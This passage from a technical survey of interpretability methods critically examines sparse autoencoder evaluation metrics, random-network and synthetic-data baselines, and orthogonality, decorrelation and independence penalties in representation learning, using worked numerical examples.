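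Both measures are averages over a large amount of text, so a missing rare feature barely changes them. If the autoencoder lacks a feature that matters for one token in 100,000, and its absence raises the cross-entropy on that token by 2, the average rises by only 0.00002. A researcher looking for an unusual but dangerous behaviour could therefore miss it even with an autoencoder that has excellent scores.

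Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictive Concept Decoders* that training on the spliced-in loss can make the latents less readable, even though this loss is closer to faithfulness than the squared error. Their own design, from the research organisation Transluce, predicts text instead of rebuilding activations. An encoder reads layer 15 of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps 16 of 32,768 learned concepts for each token. A lightly retrained copy of the same model receives these concepts in place of a stretch of text and predicts the words that follow.

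One study compared the concepts of a new design with the latents of ordinary autoencoders and of two autoencoders trained on the KL divergence. It scored readability by having one language model describe what activates a unit and another use the description to predict where the unit will be active. With fewer than 36 million tokens of training data, the new design scored best. With more data, ordinary autoencoders with 50 active latents overtook it, while the new design and both KL autoencoders levelled off. The KL autoencoders also got worse at covering personal attributes of the user, such as marital status.

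Huang and colleagues speculate that the KL loss may be too easy to reduce and so provide too little signal. The comparison covers only one language model and at most 144 million tokens, but there, a loss closer to the desired property, faithfulness, did not produce better units.

### Reconstruction against sparsity

An autoencoder with no limit on its active latents can reconstruct its input perfectly without those latents being interpretable, so its reconstruction error means little without a measure of sparsity. The usual measure is L0, the average number of latents active per input. Plotting error against L0 for several autoencoders gives a frontier along which lower error requires more active latents.

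The method of enforcing sparsity moves this frontier. Take three inputs, (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and fixed latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1). With an average of one active latent per input, the common methods give different errors:

| Method | Rule | Activations left over the three inputs | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 6 | subtract 3, drop what falls to zero or below | 1, 2, 3 | 41 |
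| TopK, k = 1 | keep the largest for each input | 2, 4, 6 | 35 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 3.5 | keep whatever exceeds the threshold | 4, 5, 6 | 14 |

The L1 penalty gives the worst reconstruction because it shrinks activations. TopK uses one latent for every input, including (1, 2), where there is little to reconstruct. JumpReLU uses no latents for (1, 2) and two for (5, 6). It learns a separate threshold for each latent, and because activations jump at the threshold, training needs an approximate gradient to adjust it. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. Here it would keep 4, 5 and 6, as JumpReLU does.

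A larger dictionary also lowers the error at the same L0, but as Martin-Linares and Ling note, results on practical tests often level off or get worse. One reason is that training for sparsity encourages latents to split. A latent for punctuation may split into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, even if the language model treats punctuation as a single category. In a related failure, called absorption, a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers.

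### Latents that never activate

Many latents in a large dictionary can end up unused. Under TopK, a latent whose activation is not among the k largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss gives its weights no gradient. A latent that is outside the top k on every input therefore stays there, and researchers call it dead.

Gao and colleagues revive dead latents by training them to reconstruct the error x − x̂ that the live latents leave. The extra loss is ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖², where ê is the dead latents' reconstruction of that error. This pushes a dead latent towards something the dictionary still lacks.

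Huang and colleagues needed a different term, because adapting this one to their design would have doubled the number of passes through the decoder. They count a concept as dead if it hasn't been in the top k for the last million tokens. For each activation x, they pick the 500 dead concepts whose encoder directions wᵢ have the largest inner products with x, and add the loss

L_aux = −(ε / 500) Σᵢ wᵢ · x

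with ε = 0.0001. Each training step therefore adds a small multiple of x to those directions. If x is (3, 4) and a dead concept has the direction (0.6, −0.8), their inner product is −1.4. Adding a tenth of x changes the direction to (0.9, −0.4) and the inner product to 1.1, so the concept is more likely to be active on similar inputs.

They trained on 72 million tokens with and without this term. Nearly a third of the concepts died without it, while more than 90% stayed active with it. Between 36 and 72 million tokens, readability scores and coverage of user attributes kept rising with the term, but without it readability stopped improving and coverage fell. Rescaling the encoder directions to equal length did not prevent concepts from dying, and neither did starting with many active concepts and gradually reducing the number.

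This term keeps concepts active, but its link to readability is weaker. Huang and colleagues also found that many inactive concepts score poorly, so the average score may have risen partly because there were fewer inactive concepts. The formula does not reward a concept for having a clear meaning or for helping to predict text, and even an autoencoder with random directions can have almost no dead latents.

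### Autoencoders on untrained networks

If good reconstruction and readability scores are evidence that an autoencoder has found what a language model learned, autoencoders should score much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

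Heap and colleagues fitted TopK autoencoders to the trained models and to several randomised versions. One version had the weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the word embeddings. As a control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. For each of 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the latent.

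The scores for the trained and randomised models were similar in many settings, and in the largest model the curves overlapped. The control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction showed broadly the same pattern. The trained and randomised models were easier to tell apart at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion. Heap and colleagues also fitted the autoencoders to ten times as much text for two of the model sizes, and the pattern did not change.

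The spliced-in loss is uninformative for a randomised model, because the model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations with their reconstructions makes no difference.

An autoencoder can find readable latents in a random network because the network does not destroy the structure of its input. If a representation is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which is a sparse sum of the same features along new directions. In a randomised language model, those features are mostly words. One latent was active on "small", another on "tasks" and another on "papers". Such latents are easy to describe, and the descriptions are easy to check.

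Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in randomised models. Some latents in the trained models were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The randomised models had no such latents, a difference that the average score did not show.

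### Data with known features

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match, although researchers working with real data don't know the right values. They counted a feature as found if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

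They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3, with an explained variance of about 0.67. JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka did about as badly. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK found 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

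A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can reconstruct vectors well even when its directions don't match the true features. In two dimensions, if 36 directions are spaced 10 degrees apart, every vector lies within 5 degrees of one of them. Scaling the nearest direction therefore reconstructs any vector with a squared error of at most 0.8% of its squared length, whatever the true features are. Covering 100 dimensions this closely would take vastly more than 3,200 directions, but combining 20 at a time makes up for much of the shortfall.

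TopK's fixed number of active latents was a disadvantage in the three-input example but apparently helped here. Korznikov and colleagues think it leaves training less freedom to settle on alternative solutions. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of real text. On another benchmark, where the features were correlated, TopK again recovered the most, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.83 at k = 100, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The explained variances were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.89.

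Sparse autoencoders may neglect rare features because using the latents elsewhere lowers error more. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as the allocation of latents among features. A simple feature needs only one latent, but for a feature with more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle, an autoencoder can keep lowering its error by adding latents that each cover a narrower part of the circle.

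Suppose the circle occurs in half of all inputs and has an error of 1/n when it has n latents, while a simple feature occurs in 1% of inputs and has an error of 1 without a latent and 0 with one. Giving the circle a seventh latent lowers the average error by 0.5 × (1/6 − 1/7), or about 0.012. Giving that latent to the simple feature would lower it by 0.01, so the simple feature gets its first latent only after the circle has seven.

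In a simulation where the most common feature behaved like this and its error fell slowly enough, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, while its reconstruction kept improving. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the error stopped falling early and extra latents on the same feature did not help.

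### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that restricted how training could change the encoder or decoder. With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay random and only the encoder learns. With a frozen encoder, random directions determine what each latent responds to, and only the thresholds and decoder directions adapt. With a soft-frozen decoder, the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

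They trained these on 500 million tokens' worth of activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, and tested them in two practical ways. Probing picks the single latent that best separates texts by, say, sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies them, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now puts the city in Japan while other facts about it stay the same. The results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with an L0 of 160 and averaged over three seeds, were:

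| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 on readability, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, and that the usual tests therefore cannot establish that features are meaningful.

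Fully trained autoencoders outperform the baselines too often to say that the baselines "match" them. Across two language models, three layers in total and two types of autoencoder, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. The frozen decoder is the best baseline at probing and the soft-frozen decoder is the best at editing, but no baseline comes close to the fully trained version on every measure.

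The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost at right angles to a given random vector, so a soft-frozen latent can move considerably towards whichever feature reduces the loss. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to such a feature. Most of the performance remained, with editing falling from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

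Readability and probing depend on when each latent is active, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is therefore the fairer test of those two measures. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for readability, so readability does distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones. The frozen encoder's accuracy of 0.64 is more of a problem for probing, because with more than 70,000 random latents to choose from, one will separate positive from negative reviews moderately well by luck.

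### Controlling for lucky latents

Statisticians address this problem of luck with a method called knockoffs. For each variable they test, they create an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but no connection of its own to the outcome. A variable passes only if it is clearly more useful than its copy.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The sample was 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and the outcome was whether each sentence was positive or negative. A single classifier received all the latents and their copies. Each latent's score was the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.

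A latent with no connection to sentiment is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of latents with strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have strongly positive scores. Enkhbayar set the threshold at the lowest value t for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. The inequality implies that at most 11 latents scored below −0.158. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries on average.

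Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. This does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, and a latent for place names would rightly fail a test about sentiment. The guarantee assumes that the copies match the latents' true distribution, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, whereas a sparse latent is often exactly zero and never negative.

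Passing shows only that a latent is associated with the labels. In the earlier example, the second latent could track sentiment perfectly and still have no effect on the output, because the next step multiplies it by zero.

### Replies in defence of sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both present their results as criticism of the usual scores, not as a refutation of autoencoders, and leave open how much autoencoders can find. Other comparisons with untrained networks favoured autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues found that readability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues recovered far more structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from one with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not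 necessarily rare in the input.

A defender can also argue that the latents an autoencoder finds in a random network are accurate, because the network does represent which word it has just received. On this view, the experiment shows only that a high score is not evidence of learned computation, not that the latents are meaningless.

Another defence is that meaning may belong to groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with five latents instead of one, and found that trained autoencoders outperformed the best frozen version by 3% to 8%. They consider this gap too small to support the defence. But at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained JumpReLU autoencoder's lead grew from 0.2% with one latent to 6.2% with five, which gives the defence some support. Even so, the defence gives up much of the original promise of autoencoders, because researchers label and edit latents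 one at a time.

Others defend autoencoders as useful without claiming that the latents are the network's true parts. Huang and colleagues regard concept directions as a compressed summary that people can inspect. Martin-Linares and Ling accept that when labels exist, simple classifiers trained on the raw activations often do as well as autoencoders or better. They think the main advantage of autoencoders is finding things that nobody thought to label.

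A latent suggests hypotheses that need separate confirmation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Huang and colleagues found date-related concepts among the most active ones in more than 90% of such comparisons. This alone is weak evidence that reading 9.11 as a date causes the error, because 9.11 looks like a date whether or not the model treats it as one. But Meng and colleagues had shown in 2024 that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrected the error.

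## Orthogonality, decorrelation and independence

A reconstruction loss does not stop two units from representing the same feature. If x is (3, 4), two identical latents along (0.6, 0.8) with activations of 2 and 3 reconstruct it as exactly as one latent with an activation of 5, and the L1 penalty is 5 either way. Designers who want distinct units therefore add a separate loss term. Papers call these terms orthogonality, decorrelation, independence or disentanglement losses, often interchangeably, but they constrain different things, and a network can satisfy one while badly violating another.

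### Directions, covariances and distributions

An orthogonality penalty depends only on the directions of the units. Let the rows of a matrix C be n directions of length 1. The entries of CCᵀ are then the cosine similarities of all pairs, with ones on the diagonal, and the penalty is

‖CCᵀ − I‖² = Σᵢ≠ⱼ (cᵢ · cⱼ)²

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a penalty of 0.72, because the sum counts their squared cosine of 0.36 twice. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, use this penalty to separate the directions of labelled concepts in image classifiers. They write that a cosine near zero suggests "orthogonality and independence", although no activations appear in the formula.

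Decorrelation concerns activations. The covariance of two units is the average product of their deviations from their means, and their correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The usual penalty is

Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)²

Whitening is stricter. It transforms the activations so that every unit has a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of zero.

Independence concerns the whole joint distribution of the activations. Two units are independent if knowing the activation of one never changes the probabilities for the other. The total correlation measures how far a set of units is from this:

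TC(z) = KL(p(z) ‖ p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(zₙ))

It is zero exactly when all the units are independent. Despite its name, it covers every kind of dependence.

Small examples show how the three properties differ. In the first, two neurons have normally distributed activations with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but projecting onto them returns the original two activations, which still have a correlation of 0.8.

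The second example uses the same neurons, h₁ and h₂, with different directions, (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1). The activations are h₁ and h₂ − 0.8h₁, whose covariance is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Since the neurons are jointly normal, these activations are also independent, even though the directions have a cosine similarity of about −0.62.

In the third, one neuron's activation x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other's is y = x². The averages of x and of xy = x³ are both zero, so the covariance is zero, but x determines y completely.

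| Units | Orthogonality penalty | Covariance | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| h₁ and h₂ − 0.8h₁ | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| x and x² | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Directions that are both orthogonal and uncorrelated always exist. For the first two neurons, they are the sum and the difference of h₁ and h₂, each divided by √2. But each direction mixes the two neurons, as in the wing-and-beak example, and is hardly easier to interpret.

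### An independence loss that detects only covariance

Total correlation is hard to estimate from samples, so many designers use the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005). HSIC builds on the definition that two variables are independent if no function of one is correlated with any function of the other (*Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, 2024).

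HSIC fixes a set of functions for each variable, computes the covariance of every pair, and adds up the squares. Suppose y = x², the functions of x are x and x², and the only function of y is y itself. The covariances are then 0 and 2/9, so HSIC is 4/81, or about 0.05, and detects the dependence. It would be zero if x² were not among the functions of x.

The kernel determines the list of functions. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many functions, enough that HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. The linear kernel corresponds only to the variables themselves. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (Ramdas and Wehbe, 2014) points out that HSIC with a linear kernel is just the size of the covariance matrix between the two variables, so it tests only for linear relationships. One of the paper's data sets has 35 measurements of how much light passes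 through a sample at different wavelengths. A plot shows a clear nonlinear relationship, but the correlation is 0.035.

Madsen and colleagues use a linear kernel in the "independence loss" of Steerling-8B. Over the m masked tokens in a batch, let Φ hold the named part of each representation and Ψ the unnamed part, both with their means subtracted. With d entries per representation, the loss is

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(m − 1))

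This is a decorrelation penalty because, for a fixed m, it is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between each entry of one part and each entry of the other.

They chose the linear kernel because the model computes each token's score linearly. If the covariances are zero, the variance of any score is the sum of a share from the named part and a share from the unnamed part. They also conclude that the two parts then share no information, which doesn't follow. If a named unit is x and an unnamed one is x², the loss can be zero even though the named unit fully determines the unnamed one. A user who saw that an unnamed concept had raised a word's score would not learn that a named concept fully explains that unnamed concept.

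Zero covariance implies independence when the variables are jointly normal, as *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) notes, but sparse activations are far from normal. A Gaussian kernel could in principle detect the dependence that covariance misses, but it requires comparing every token in the batch with every other, and Ramdas and Wehbe's work is motivated by the difficulty of detecting nonlinear dependence in small samples.

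### Any rotation will do

A penalty may reach zero without determining which units the representation uses. A whitened representation has covariance matrix I, and applying any rotation R leaves it unchanged, since RIRᵀ = RRᵀ = I. A whitening penalty therefore gives the same score to readable units and to every rotated mixture of them. An orthogonality penalty does too, because rotating all the directions together leaves their cosines unchanged. Concept whitening, a method for models with labelled concepts, uses the labels to choose the rotation.

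An independence penalty can sometimes recover features that a decorrelation penalty cannot. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the representation is one of the four points (±1, ±1). Rotating by 45 degrees moves these points to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The covariance matrix is I before and after. But in the rotated version one unit is zero whenever the other is not, so the units are dependent, and the total correlation rises from 0 to 0.69. Minimising the total correlation would recover the original features.

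This is the idea behind independent component analysis, which recovers independent sources from a linear mixture. Comon proved in 1994 that it works if the sources are not normally distributed. It fails for normal sources because rotating independent normal variables of equal variance gives independent normal variables again.

Minimizing a sparsity penalty would instead select the rotated version, which mixes the true features, because the L1 penalty is 1.41 at each rotated point and 2 at each original point. If the true features were the ones that are never active together, the sparsity penalty would recover them and the independence penalty would mix them. The four points form the same square in both cases, so the data can't show which penalty is right.

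### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each underlying factor of the data, such as the size or colour of an object, affects only one unit. The theorem has the following assumptions:

- There are at least two factors, and they are independent of one another.
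- They have a probability density, so they vary continuously.
- The method sees only the data x, never the factors z, and nothing restricts how the factors produce the data.

Under these assumptions, infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of z unchanged but make each entry of f(z) depend on every entry of z almost everywhere.

For two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such function converts each factor to the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts the results back to percentiles. The factors (0.5, 0.84) become the normal values (0, 1), then (−0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.24, 0.76). Lowering only the second original factor to 0.5 changes both new factors, giving (0.5, 0.5). Yet over the whole population, the new factors are still independent and evenly spread.

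Suppose a method finds units that match z perfectly. The same data could have come from f(z), through a process that first undoes f. The method would then return the same units, which are completely entangled relative to f(z). No loss computed from x alone can avoid this, however much data there is.

The theorem covers methods that must work on arbitrary data, and all the replies to it drop that requirement. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concedes that the theorem ignores structure that real generative processes may have, and that some models may naturally settle on z instead of f(z). For example, size and colour may produce images by a simpler rule than their scrambled versions do. Locatello and colleagues accept this too, but require that any such inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) single out one solution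 and that this solution match the data. In the four-point example, sparsity and independence both meet the first requirement, and which of them meets the second depends on how the data were generated.

Labels are the most direct way to rule out rotations of the units. If the loss compares the first unit with a human judgement of size, rotating the units raises the loss. Weaker information can also help, such as pairs of images known to share a factor or the order of frames in a video.

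### Buying independence with reconstruction error

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017, was an early attempt to obtain disentangled units from a loss term alone. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each input, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean and a variance for every unit. The decoder then rebuilds the input from a random sample with those means and variances. The loss is

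L = reconstruction loss + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the input x, and N(0, I) is a normal distribution with independent units. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger value.

Averaged over the data, the KL term is the sum of the information that the units carry about the input, the total correlation of the units, and the mismatch between each unit's marginal distribution and the standard normal. Raising β therefore penalizes dependence between units more heavily, but it also penalizes the information that the decoder needs.

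Suppose the input consists of two independent, normally distributed features with variances 4 and 1, and the reconstruction loss is the squared error. A unit that reconstructs a feature of variance v with average error D must carry at least ½ ln(v/D) of information, so the best solution minimises D + (β/2) ln(v/D) for each feature. The minimum is at D = β/2, or at D = v if v is smaller, in which case the unit carries no information. With β = 1, both features have an error of 0.5. With β = 4, the errors are 2 and 1, and the second feature is no longer represented. The total error has tripled without making the units more independent, because they were already independent at β = 1.

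Later variants tried to avoid penalising the information that the code carries about the input. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation by itself, and DIP-VAE-I pushes the covariance matrix of the encoder's means towards a diagonal one. Locatello and colleagues compared six of these methods, including the β-VAE, on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, and scored how well the units matched the factors.

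No method was consistently best. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a run with a bad strength to beat a run with a good one.

The penalties mostly worked as designed, and the total correlation of the sampled units generally fell as the strength rose. But VAE users normally read the means, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. Noise added by the encoder can lower the correlation of the samples without changing the means. Take two units whose means have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each unit cuts the correlation of the samples to 0.009 and leaves the means unchanged. Only DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly, kept their total correlation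 low, and it did not consistently produce better-matched units either.

These measurements of total correlation came from fitting a normal distribution to the units, so they miss any dependence that leaves covariances at zero. Locatello and colleagues saw largely the same pattern with mutual information, which can detect such dependence.

Without labels, it is also hard to tell a good run from a bad one. Reconstruction error and the other scores available without labels showed no clear relationship with disentanglement. Reusing the best settings from one image set on another, with disentanglement measured by the same score, did at least as well as picking a model at random in only 59% of trials. These results come from small, mostly synthetic images and a fixed range of penalty strengths, and Locatello and colleagues warn that other models might give different results.

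### How many directions fit

A penalty on directions also runs into geometry, since a space of d dimensions has room for at most d orthogonal directions. The smallest possible penalty for n directions of length 1 follows from the eigenvalues of CCᵀ. They add up to n, and at most d of them are above zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when the total is spread evenly over d eigenvalues, which gives d × (n/d)² = n²/d. The n ones on the diagonal of CCᵀ are not part of the penalty, so for n ≥ d

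‖CCᵀ − I‖² ≥ n²/d − n

For three vectors in a plane, the penalty is at least 9/2 − 3 = 1.5. It equals 1.5 when the vectors are 120 degrees apart, because each cosine is then −0.5 and each of the six ordered pairs contributes (−0.5)² = 0.25.

When there are more units than dimensions, minimizing the penalty does not guarantee distinct units. For four vectors in a plane, the minimum is 4. Four directions spaced 45 degrees apart reach it, but so do (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), where every unit has a duplicate. Avoiding duplicates requires limiting the largest cosine instead of the sum of squares.

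The Welch bound says how low the largest cosine can be. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, give a general form, whose simplest case is

largest |cosine| ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees. Reaching it exactly may be impossible, but random directions come fairly close. Two of them typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, and the largest among all two billion pairs should be around 0.1.

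These small cosines still matter when many units are active together. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem on when a sparse sum has only one possible reading. If the largest cosine between directions is μ, no other combination of K or fewer directions gives the same sum, provided that

K < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

At the Welch bound of 0.015, this allows 33 active units, while at 0.1 it allows only 5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so sums with more active units may also be unique. The theorem also assumes that the directions are known, so it supports sparsity as an answer to the rotation problem only once someone has found the right directions.

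A large model has room for nearly orthogonal directions even when it has many more units than dimensions. If enforcing near-orthogonality makes a network worse, the cause must be the data or the training. Miller and colleagues found that applying an orthogonality penalty to an autoencoder's decoder directions did not significantly change accuracy on school mathematics problems.

### Concepts that belong together

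A decorrelation or independence penalty is most likely to conflict with the data when two concepts often occur together, as beaks and feathers do. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, 45 show both a beak and feathers, 45 show neither, 5 show only a beak and 5 show only feathers. The two concepts then have a correlation of 0.8. Two units that detect them correctly in every photograph have the same correlation, so the penalty can reach zero only if at least one unit makes errors.

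If both units have yes-or-no outputs and the beak unit stays correct, decorrelation requires the feathers unit to output "yes" at the same rate for photographs with and without a beak. The true rates are 90% with a beak and 10% without, so the feathers unit must be wrong on at least 40 of the 100 photographs.

If the feathers unit can take any value, it can instead become "feathers minus 0.8 times beak". This has zero covariance with the beak unit, but it is 0.2 for an ordinary bird and 1 for a feather duster. The unit now measures how much more feathery a picture is than expected given its beak. That is a legitimate quantity, but calling it "feathers" is misleading.

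An orthogonality penalty does not force this error, because two units can be active on the same picture even if their directions are at right angles. The penalty may even correct a mistake in estimated directions. A concept's direction is often estimated as the average representation of pictures with the concept minus the average of pictures without it. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) to its representation for a beak and (0, 1) for feathers. If each feature is 80 percentage points more common in pictures with the other than in pictures without it, the estimated directions are (1, 0.8) for the beak and (0.8, 1) for feathers, and their cosine is 0.98. The closest orthogonal pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the directions the network uses.

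Erogullari and colleagues worked with estimated directions of this kind for 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Neckties and moustaches, for instance, had similar directions because they tend to occur in the same pictures. The researchers trained all the directions together on the usual loss plus α times the orthogonality penalty. To check that a direction still tracked its attribute, they used the AUROC, the probability that a random picture with the attribute scores higher than a random picture without it.

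For α between 0.0001 and 1, the directions could become almost perfectly orthogonal while their average AUROC rose slightly above that of directions trained without the penalty. At much larger values of α, AUROC dropped sharply. Erogullari and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty outweighing the other loss, but orthogonality itself probably did not cause it. Training with moderate α produced orthogonal directions that worked well, and their penalty would be near zero under any α. More likely, a huge α made the optimiser stop at the first orthogonal set it reached from its random start.

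The average also hides differences between attributes. In a run that started from already trained directions, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most. Age may be hard to isolate because it shows in a face largely through other attributes, such as grey hair.

Editing is a more direct test. When Erogullari and colleagues moved an image generator's representation along the original necktie direction, some faces also gained moustaches and glasses. The orthogonal direction added the tie with fewer side effects, though the evidence is a set of example pictures.

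They then ran a controlled test on a blond-hair classifier. They stamped a date on 40% of the blond training pictures and 0.5% of the others, so the classifier learned to rely on the stamp. They also added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the rest. Removing the original stamp direction from the classifier's activations made it much less accurate on clean pictures, while removing the orthogonal direction kept it accurate on both clean and stamped pictures.

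A date stamp and a white box are unrelated, however, so separating them is clearly right. It is harder to decide whether to separate attributes linked by more than coincidence. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" also had similar directions, and smiling lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth. An edit that added a smile without changing the cheeks would isolate the concept but make the face look less natural.

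Storing related concepts along similar directions may also help a network. Suppose it adds (1, 0) for a beak and (0.8, 0.6) for feathers, perhaps because both support the conclusion "bird". These directions are not orthogonal, so any orthogonal pair misdescribes the network. A person can still read the two concepts separately, because this requires only that their directions are not parallel. The dot product with (0.6, −0.8) is 0.6 for a beak and 0 for feathers, and the dot product with (0, 1) is 0 for a beak and 0.6 for feathers. These reading directions are not orthogonal either. Noise affects the readings more because they are weaker than the reading of 1 that orthogonal unit directions would give.

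Erogullari and colleagues offer a version of the penalty with a separate weight for chosen pairs of concepts. In the date-stamp test, they raised this weight to 100 for some pairs. A weight below 1 relaxes the penalty, so a designer could separate the stamp from the box while letting the concepts for smiles and cheeks overlap. Choosing the weights requires knowing which correlations in the data are accidental.

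## Orthogonality terms in models with labelled concepts

A decorrelation penalty gives the same score to interpretable units and to every rotated mixture of them, but a designer can use labels to choose among them. With labelled pictures of beds and aeroplanes, for example, the designer can rotate a layer's axes until one has high values for beds and another for aeroplanes. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) presents an image classifier that does this during training.

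### Concept whitening

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 but leave the neurons correlated. Concept whitening replaces one of these layers. It first whitens the representation z:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. It then looks for orthogonal axes q₁, q₂ and so on, each of length 1, one for every labelled concept. The best axes maximise

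Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over the example pictures of concept j)

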